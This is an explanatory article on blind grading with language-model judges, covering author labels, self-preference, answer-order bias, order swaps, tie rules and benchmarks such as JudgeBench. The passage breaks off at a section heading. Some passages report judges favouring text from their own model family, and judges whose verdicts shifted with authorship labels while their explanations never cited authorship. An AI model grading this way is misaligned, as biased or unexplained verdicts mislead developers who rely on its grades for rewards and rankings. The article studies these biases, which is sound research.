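# Blinding graders to model identity, authorship and answer order

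## What a grader can be kept from knowing, and how to tell whether it helps

Blind grading means judging work without knowing who or what produced it, as when universities replace the names on exam scripts with numbers. It matters for language models because their developers have to rate very large numbers of answers, and facts unrelated to an answer's quality can affect its rating. A grader is any person or model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Because people are slow and expensive, model judges now do much of the grading. These are language models that grade the output of other language models, and sometimes their own.

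### Pairs and single scores

In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or, if the rules allow, declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, the grader reads one answer and gives it a number, often using a rubric that describes what each score means. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists a third format, in which the grader ranks a list of answers.

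The grades are used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and leaderboards, which rank systems by marks or votes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lists two more uses. During training, a grade can serve as the reward that pushes a model towards some answers and away from others. A judge can also pick which of a system's several candidate answers to send to a user. Specially trained reward models score each answer separately and the higher score wins, so a grader that scores one answer at a time can also compare two.

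The two formats can give different results. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models grade 29 pairs of good answers fifty times in each format. The paired answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet in the pairwise format each judge usually repeated its verdict, with 96% and 94% of the fifty comparisons on the median question coming out the same way. A forced choice may overstate a small difference. It may also pick up a difference that the scale is too coarse to show, since both sets of answers averaged above nine out of ten.

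### Four facts that can sway a grader

Four facts can sway a grader without bearing on an answer's quality: the name of the system that wrote it, whether a person or a machine wrote it, whether the grader itself wrote it, and where it appears relative to the other answer.

Names are the easiest to hide, because they reach the grader through an author label that whoever runs the test can leave out. The same goes for a label that says "human" or "AI". Such labels can change a grader's choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) kept each pair of texts fixed and swapped invented labels between them. On pairs of short stories, Google's Gemma-3-27B picked the first story 45 percentage points more often when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model than when the labels were swapped. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the gap was 16 points. None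 of the six judges mentioned authorship in more than 2% of its explanations, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. Deleting the labels would have removed it, because only the labels differed.

Deleting labels that identify the author does less when a grader can guess the author from the style, and Tan and colleagues point out that models have distinct styles. A model judge's own authorship is even harder to hide, because the judge may favour text like its own even without a label (self-preference). In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge answers from all four. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges, even though no judge graded text it had written itself. The cue is probably the wording, since judges gave each successive word or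 word-piece of a same-family answer about twice the probability, on average, that they gave to other families' text. Controlling for this predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not call it the cause.

When a fact can't be hidden from the grader, an experimenter can sometimes make it the same for both answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares different ways of feeding documents to a model. GPT-5.1 both writes and judges the answers, so a preference for its own text favours neither. This works only when the experiment isn't comparing models, and it can make judging harder. JudgeBench also draws both answers in each pair from one model, which makes the pairs unusually hard for that model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer in 64.3% of pairs written by GPT-4o and in 44.8% of pairs it had written itself.

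Answer order can't be removed, because one answer has to come first, so the experimenter can only randomize it or grade each pair twice with the answers in opposite positions (an order swap). Order can also affect single-answer scoring, because a rubric is itself a list of options, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They rotated a five-point rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every position; a judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last-listed option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%. When a judge scored several qualities at once, such as coherence and relevance, the order of those qualities also affected the scores.

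### Three measures of success

An experimenter who deletes the labels and shuffles the answers can check whether this helped in three ways. The first is to measure invariance, which is whether the verdict stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes. If swapping the order of two answers changes which one the grader prefers, that pair is a flip, and fewer flips mean more invariance. The second is to compare the verdicts with the opinions of human raters. The third is to compare them with the ground truth, which is an answer's correctness as determined independently by a test or an answer key.

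Invariance alone proves very little, because a judge that picks the wrong answer in every pair, whatever the order or labels, is perfectly invariant. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs invariance with sensitivity, the probability that a verdict changes when an edit changes the correct verdict, and proves that a judge can have any combination of the two. Harmless and meaningful edits never overlap, so one can build a judge with any chosen probability of keeping its verdict on harmless edits and any chosen probability of changing it on meaningful ones.

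Real judges show the gap too. Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change it. Measuring sensitivity still doesn't replace checking whether the verdicts are correct. When only two verdicts are possible, a judge that is always wrong changes its verdict exactly when the correct verdict changes, so it scores perfectly on both invariance and sensitivity.

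A judge can give the same verdicts on every run and still be biased or inaccurate. One that always picks the first answer will repeat its verdicts perfectly, but it will reverse every one of them when the answers are swapped. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on repeated grading for 97.3% of answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores tracked human ratings less closely than Qwen's did.

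Agreement with people is the usual check. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the standard form for each format: for pairs, how often the judge ranks the preferred answer higher; for single scores, the correlation with reference ratings. (Those references sometimes come from GPT-4 rather than from people.) Because two graders will agree now and then by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

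$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck.

Human opinion is an imperfect standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators of legal reasoning hardly agreed on how comprehensive an analysis was. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.09. Three model judges agreed with one another at 0.41, but only weakly with the human average. People also respond to appearances. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of graded conversations.

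Ground truth avoids this, where it exists. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench by asking GPT-4o hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, checking every answer automatically, and keeping the questions that drew both correct and incorrect answers. The resulting 350 pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect answer. Essays and advice have no answer key, which is why human ratings remain in use.

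Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 model judges through tests of all three kinds. Their position-bias figure is the distance from one half of the share of wins that went to the answer in one position. Five of the judges show how loosely the measures hang together:

| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Kappa with human experts (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
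|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.289 |

GPT-5.4-mini had almost no position bias, but of the 21 judges it agreed least with the human experts. DeepSeek V3.2 had seven times as much bias and ranked third on human agreement. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on agreement with people and twentieth on agreement with correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on every measure, so the measures do not have to conflict, but a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

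### Average bias and errors on single items

The position-bias column is an average, so it can look good even when many individual verdicts are wrong. In a hypothetical comparison, systems X and Y each answer the same 1,000 questions. On 800 of the pairs, the judge picks the better answer regardless of order, and X's answer is better in 440 of them. On the other 200, the judge always picks the answer shown first, although X's is better in 120 and Y's in 80. X should therefore win 560 of the 1,000 comparisons.

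| Order of the answers | Wins for X | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 640 | 80 |
| Y always first | 440 | 120 |
| Random for each pair | about 540 | about 100 |

Random assignment gets the ranking right. Neither system gains from its position, and X comes out ahead, though its lead is a little too small because 200 pairs are effectively decided at random. But the judge still picks the first answer on those 200 pairs and gets about half of them wrong, which is more mistakes than it makes under the unfair order that always puts X first. Adding questions would make the averages more stable, but one verdict in ten would still be wrong.

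In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied nine models that choose from a supplied list of options without writing out a verdict. On six tasks with graded scales, the models made the same choice under two random orderings of the options on only 58% to 78% of items, depending on the model. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the original and shuffled orders. Some right choices became wrong, and some wrong ones became right. With accuracy between 22% and 29%, a switch could also easily be from one wrong grade to another.

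A small average effect does not show that single items are unaffected. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five answers in which the chance of coming top ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% across positions, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The study shuffles the order for every call, which spreads the remaining advantage among the five models but cannot show how many rankings would have changed under another order. The same caution applies to the author-label results of Marioriyad and colleagues. They measure shift as the difference between two selection rates, so the near-zero result for gender labels could come from a judge that ignores gender or from one whose choices shift toward each gender equally often.

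How much position bias matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard averages over thousands of verdicts, while a system that picks one of several candidate answers acts on each verdict. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt in two ways, once with the rubric in its normal order and once averaging over rotated versions of it. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the weakest average position bias, it differed on 21% to 38%.

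Single scores have a similar problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, although all twelve correlated with the human marks about equally well. Grading each essay repeatedly did not help, because averaging a harsh judge's marks does not make them less harsh. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human marks, removed the severity but reduced the typical error per essay only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, had failed 56% of all essays when the human reference passed them. The correction reduced that to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed another 16% that should have failed, so its pass or fail result was still wrong for 26% of all essays.

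## Judging each pair of answers in both orders

Many verdicts can depend on position even when the average position bias is low. Judging each pair in both orders identifies them. The judge first compares the answers with X in slot A and Y in slot B. In a separate call, it sees the same prompt with the answers swapped and no record of its earlier verdict. The experimenter then matches each letter to the answer in that slot. If the judge picks A and then B, it has chosen X both times. If it picks A twice, it has chosen X and then Y, which is a flip towards the first slot. Picking B twice is a flip towards the second slot.

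If the judge can declare a tie, it may pick X in one order and call a tie in the other. It has then changed its verdict without reversing its preference, so the consistency figure depends partly on how a study counts these pairs.

### Early tests and a larger one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare answers to 80 questions. When ChatGPT judged the open model Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT's own answers, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed ChatGPT's verdict on 82.5% of the questions and GPT-4's on 46.3%. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, its verdict changed on only 5.0%, an early sign that order matters most when the two answers are close in quality.

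Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, deliberately tested judges on similar answers by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice. Even people sometimes could not tell the two answers apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 75.0% of pairs, but some of that was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When they renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of its remaining inconsistent verdicts favoured the second slot.

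Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues still left the examples out of their main experiments, because the longer prompt cost four times as much and higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a much larger study of the swap, with 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations. They took questions from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a software development benchmark, and compared answers from about 40 systems with those of a fixed baseline. They also repeated some prompts three times without a swap and found that, for most judges, the flips were not just random variation. Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeats on DevBench but was consistent after a swap on only 23% of pairs.

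Their measure of direction runs from −1 to 1 and equals the share of pairs that flip towards the second slot minus the share that flip towards the first. The table gives it in percentage points, and a positive number means a lean towards the second slot.

| Judge | Consistent, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Consistent, DevBench | Lean, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | +1 | 76% | +22 |
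| GPT-4 | 82% | +2 | 83% | −13 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −12 | 80% | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −5 | 89% | −3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | +18 | 23% | +75 |

GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. Its net lean was only +2 because about 10% of pairs went one way and 8% the other, which mostly cancelled out. On DevBench it leaned towards the first slot instead. A judge's position bias on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its bias on another.

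The swap also extends to longer lists. For three answers, Shi and colleagues used three orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position, and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same winner every time. With three answers instead of two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 82% to 67%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 70% to 34%. Some fall is expected, since three verdicts must now match instead of two.

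### What to do with two verdicts

Swapping the order reveals which verdicts flip but not which answer is better, so much depends on how the flips are handled. In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. It is right in both orders on 60 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and flips on 30, giving one right verdict and one wrong one for each of those 30.

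| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Use one order, chosen at random | 75 of 100 right, on average |
| Call a flip a tie worth half a point | 75 points of 100 |
| Discard flips | 60 of 70 right (86%), no verdict on 30 |
| Count a pair as right only if both verdicts are right | 60 of 100 right |
| Average the judge's probabilities, if the average is right on 70% of flips | 81 of 100 right |
| Average the judge's probabilities, if the average is right on 40% of flips | 72 of 100 right |

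The judge and its underlying verdicts are the same in every row, but its score ranges from 60% to 86%. When a verdict flips because the answers swapped places, only averaging can resolve it correctly, though averaging can also do worse than picking an order at random.

Zheng and colleagues **called a flip a tie**, declaring a winner only if it won in both orders. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes this rule as widely adopted, including for producing the preference data that trains other models. In the example, it scores no better than a random order, though it does flag the 30 doubtful pairs. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that the rule doubles the judging time without making the judge more reliable, and instead trains a judge on examples in both orders.

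Giving a tie half a point is also a choice. Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule on five judges and counted a tie as wrong whenever the reference label was not a tie. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, where people sometimes called a tie themselves, the rule raised agreement with the human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, whose pairs each contain one clearly better answer and one with superficial appeal, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The scoring causes this loss because no tie can be correct on LLMBar. When a judge's verdict flips with the answer order, the rule replaces a verdict that had an even chance of being right with a tie, which is always wrong. The same would happen on any test where one answer is always correct, such as JudgeBench.

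Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible, because all five judges had bias scores of 0.04 or less on pairs of identical answers. This is weak evidence, because the judges of 2023 also always called identical answers a tie, yet they often changed their verdicts when the order was swapped if the answers differed slightly. In Soumik's own MT-Bench test, swapping the order left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties on 32.8% of pairs. Asking for a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in the same prompt cut that to 12.5%, because its verdicts in the two orders disagreed less often.

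**Discarding flips.** The accuracy on the remaining pairs can look impressive, so it needs to come with the number of pairs that remain. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with people in two ways:

| Judge | Agreement, flips counted as ties | Agreement, ties and flips left out | Share of votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
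| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Leaving out the ties and flips makes the three judges look almost equally good. GPT-4's advantage is mainly that it reaches a usable verdict more often. (Some of the missing votes are ties declared by people, which no judge could have avoided.)

Discarding pairs where the verdict changes with the order makes sense when another method can judge them. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tests a judge that picks the best image from a small pool. When asked only for its choice, the open model Qwen changed its pick with the order on 54.0% of prompts. Its advantage over a random pick was 0.047 across all prompts and 0.123 on the 46.0% where it picked the same image in every order. These figures imply that it did no better than chance on the other prompts, so ignoring its picks there lost little.

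Wang and colleagues sampled several GPT-4 verdicts in each order and passed the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts to three human annotators. Agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Much of that gain was automatic, because the annotators' majority was also the standard used to measure agreement. But the rise implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about nine of the 16 questions passed on, compared with 30 of all 80, so it was wrong more often when its verdicts were mixed.

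*Amulet* (2025), which tests judges on conversations with several turns, gives credit only when the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer would score zero under this rule, compared with 50% if each pair were shown once in random order. A judge that tosses a coin for each verdict would score 25%, compared with 50%. A score of 60% is therefore a better result under this rule than in a test that shows each pair once, and the two kinds of score shouldn't be compared directly.

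**Averaging probabilities.** Many models can supply a probability along with a verdict. If the judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second, the pair is a flip, but the average is 65% and X wins. The formula in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) is simply

$$\bar{p}_X = \frac{p_X + p_X^{\text{swap}}}{2}.$$

Since each answer occupies each slot once, the result can't depend on which order came first. But averaging improves accuracy only if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right, which is the difference between the 81 and the 72 in the example. The judge must also report a degree of confidence, because two opposing verdicts given only as letters always average to one half.

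*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, for stronger judges whose preferences are recorded as continuous values, judging in both orders counters position bias better than assigning a random order. But judging in both orders takes two calls, and two calls in the same order might help too. Wang and colleagues' experiment allows a fair comparison because they averaged six scores per answer in both conditions. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of questions when all six scores came from one randomly chosen order, and on 62.5% when three came from each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. On 80 questions, those gains are one or two more correct verdicts for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT. Asking for the explanation before the score and averaging repeated samples produced most of the improvement over their original method.

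### Estimating the order effect

Averaging can distort a ranking even when it picks the right winner in every pair. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, therefore estimate each judge's order effect and subtract it. They give every system $i$ a score $s_i$ and every judge $k$ a single order effect $b_k$. The probability $p$ that the judge prefers system $i$ to system $j$ follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j + a\,b_k,$$

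where $a$ is 1 if system $i$'s answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive $b_k$ means a lean towards the first slot.

Suppose system $i$ leads by 1 and the order effect is 2. The judge prefers $i$ 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 61%. Without the order effect, the figure would be 73%. Averaging keeps the right winner but understates the lead, and it shrinks different leads by different proportions. On the score scale, a true lead of 1 becomes 0.45 and a true lead of 2 becomes 1.05. If X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 1, the averaged leads are 0.45 for each of those pairs and 1.05 for X over Z. No set of scores can produce all three, because X's lead over Z would have to equal the sum of the other two, 0.90.

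The model can recover the order effect even when the judge sees each pair only once. If X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X, the scores cancel when the three equations are added, leaving $3b_k$. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders, then tested a subset with only 5% of comparisons swapped. Pooling the verdicts without regard to order predicted human choices markedly worse, while their method stayed stable on all three datasets.

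Assuming that each judge has one fixed order effect is risky. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for one answer position reversed between benchmarks, and changing the prompt's layout can also reverse a judge's preference.

### Flips in news summaries

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about layout in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) each summarize 200 science articles that The Guardian published between July and October 2025. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, for a total of 1,200 pairs per judge.

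Zarei and colleagues first had to control for length, because the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. They had the models revise each summary until it was within 10% of a target length, which was a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser was about one word.

The judges made every comparison twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with the article after them. They had to choose a winner.

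| Judge | Position of article | Pairs that flip | Towards first slot | Towards second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 25.2% | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
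| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 53.2% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% |

Between 24% and 53% of pairs flipped. The first summary is next to the article when the article comes first, and the second is next to it when the article comes last. In seven of the eight settings, more flips went towards the summary next to the article, though the difference was only one percentage point for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the pattern most clearly. It leaned almost entirely towards the first summary when the article came first and strongly towards the second when the article came last, so the position it favours depends on the prompt.

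Some of these flips are probably random. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts on 50 of the articles, with the article last. Between repeats, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts, but GPT-5-mini changed 12.8% and GPT-OSS-120b 14.9%. A judge that varies this much would often change its verdict after a swap even if position had no effect. Random variation could account for much of GPT-OSS-120b's 23.7%, especially as its flips in that setting were split almost evenly between the slots.

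The verdicts that stayed the same in both orders rarely contradicted each other. For each article, Zarei and colleagues checked every group of three summaries for circles, in which the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Circles appeared in no more than 1.7% of the groups where all three comparisons had a consistent winner. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups met that condition, so discarding the verdicts that changed with the order left too few to rank the summaries of most articles.

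### Letting the judge say "Equal"

Adding a tie option often didn't reduce order disagreements on its own, although it should help if judges fall back on position when they can't separate two summaries. Zarei and colleagues count a pair as an order disagreement if the verdict flips or if the judge says "Equal" in only one order. By that measure, the option increased disagreement in six of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini flipped on 12.8% of pairs instead of 27.1%, but it said "Equal" in only one order on another 26.4%.

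Offering the "Equal" option changed which summaries DeepSeek-V3.1 chose, even though it used that option for only one of its 2,400 pairs. With the article first, its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

Zarei and colleagues then combined the "Equal" option with a more careful procedure. The judge first writes a separate analysis of each summary, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then uses both analyses to compare the summaries on each criterion, and may answer "Equal" on any of them. The judge uses the same analyses for both orders, so order can affect only the final comparison.

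The study's main result is that this combination reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% across the eight settings. The starting point was criterion-by-criterion judging with neither the analyses nor the tie option, which was often less consistent than simply asking for the better summary:

| Judge | Position of article | Overall choice, no "Equal" | By criterion, no "Equal" or analysis | By criterion, with both | Same winner in both orders, with both |
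|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
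| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The first three percentage columns show order disagreement. Compared with the plain forced choice, the full procedure reduced it by 21% to 66% in seven settings and increased it for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is rougher because it sets one overall choice against judgments on four separate criteria.

The last column shows the drawback. The judge picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and it chose "Equal" both times on 51% to 67%. Many of those ties may be right, since two well-written summaries of the same length can be equally fluent. But a judge that always chose "Equal" would also show no disagreement between the two orders.

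The remaining disagreement was mostly about informativeness, meaning which summary keeps more of the important facts. Median disagreement across the eight settings was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked a different summary the second time in 42% to 51% of comparisons, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings and had no answer key, so their results measure only whether each judge agrees with itself. They can't show whether the full procedure picks better summaries, or whether people would also consider the "Equal" pairs equal. The results may also not apply to newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* detected no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. It did find position bias in every typed decision model, an alternative kind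 of judge, and recommends asking those models in both orders.

### Telling the judge to ignore order

Telling the judge not to let order affect its verdict is cheaper than judging each pair twice, but it does not reliably work. The prompt that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023 included such an instruction, yet when ChatGPT judged its own answers against Vicuna's, the outcome still changed with the order on 82.5% of the questions.

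Telling a model to avoid position bias can make the bias worse. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, in which eight models together chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", telling the models to "avoid any position biases" raised their preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. Other labels gave different results. In one set-up that had been more balanced without the instruction, adding it reduced option A's share of the choices to 26.6%. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" worked better, reducing the bias by four to seven points, but some bias usually remained.

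Padolsey doesn't establish why the instruction backfires. One obstacle is that a judge reading a pair only once has no second verdict to compare, so it can't detect whether position is affecting it or in which direction. Any correction is therefore a guess and may overshoot. Zarei and colleagues' results also suggest that almost any rewording can shift the balance between slots. When they added the "Equal" option, GPT-4o-mini's share of choices for the first slot rose from 37.2% to 59.5% with the article last, even though the model rarely chose "Equal".

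Telling judges to ignore the order of the options seems to do nothing for rubric scores. Xu and colleagues tried several prompts on the rotated five-point rubrics described earlier and measured how unevenly the judges favoured the different positions. With this instruction, the unevenness was 0.99 times its original level, averaged over 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Asking for a step-by-step check brought it to 0.92. Showing the judge two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, helped most and brought it down to 0.66, but the position effect remained statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations.

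## Order corrections tested against known correct answers

When a judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one in both orders, it is right both times, wrong both times, or right once, which is a flip (ties aside). An order correction acts on flips, so its value depends on what share of the judge's errors are flips rather than errors made in both orders.

### How JudgeBench builds and scores its pairs

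Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the idea that a model that cannot answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each of its 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer, both by GPT-4o. Of these pairs, 154 test college-level knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming. Some of GPT-4o's answers had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting, which would have given judges an easy clue. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check each solution regardless of format, and dropped the answers on which the two checks disagreed.

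Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It earns credit if it picks the correct answer twice, or once with a tie the other time. A flip counts as an error, and so do two ties.

The original scores, published in 2025, were low. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted only to pick the better answer and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.1% and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

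Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing rate of 50%, but tossing a coin for each verdict would score only 25%. A judge could score 50% by guessing only if it kept the same guess after the answers were swapped. GPT-4o's 50.9% may therefore include real skill, hidden by verdicts that changed with the swap. The opposite may be true of the open judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares embeddings (numerical representations of text). It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, too close to 50% to show any skill. If it had none, it must have made much the same guesses in both orders.

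Recent judges do far better. When Norman and colleagues collected one verdict per pair in March and April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the answer key on 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6% and GPT-5.4 on 81.2%. These results aren't directly comparable with the original figures, because one verdict is an easier test than two. GPT-4o, for example, scored 66.7% here. The percentages also seem to exclude pairs where the judge named no winner. The kappas for the top two judges, 0.841 and 0.875, imply that they were right on about 92% and 94% of all pairs.

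Even so, the best of these judges have very probably passed o3-mini's 80.9%. A judge that is right on 92% of pairs in each order must be right in both orders on at least 84% of them, because at worst the 8% it gets wrong in one order are all different pairs from the 8% it gets wrong in the other.

### Separating flips from errors in both orders

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, define several scores that two verdicts make possible. Consistent accuracy counts only pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. Optimistic accuracy counts pairs that it gets right in at least one. If $r$ is the share of pairs right in both orders, $f$ the share of flips and $w$ the share wrong in both, and there are no ties, then

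$$\text{consistent} = r, \qquad \text{average single order} = r + \tfrac{f}{2}, \qquad \text{optimistic} = r + f = 1 - w.$$

Any rule that chooses between a judge's two verdicts must have an accuracy between $r$ and $r+f$. Tan and colleagues' appendix has enough detail to calculate all three shares for two judges, each a version of Llama 3.1 that the company Skywork trained to compare answers. Neither judge declared a tie or gave an unusable verdict.

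| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders | Average single order | Ceiling for choosing between verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Skywork 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% | 24.3% | 66.6% | 75.7% |

Both judges were wrong in both orders more often than they changed their verdict when the order was swapped. Resolving every changed verdict correctly would add about nine percentage points to their single-order accuracy and still leave about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Order was a much bigger problem for JudgeLM-7B, an older judge that gave inconsistent verdicts on 59.7% of pairs. It also declared some ties, so its errors don't divide as neatly into these two types.

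Several benchmarks now report consistent accuracy. Xu, Bansal and colleagues use it for 2,000 pairs of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, and the best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. Some of those pairs are labelled from human ratings rather than a strict answer key. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to models that judge recorded speech. One of them, SpeechJudge-7B, was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the better recording came second. The five judges ranked in the same order on consistency, accuracy and consistent accuracy, so a judge's consistency can sometimes be a good guide to its accuracy.

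### PINE: neither answer comes first

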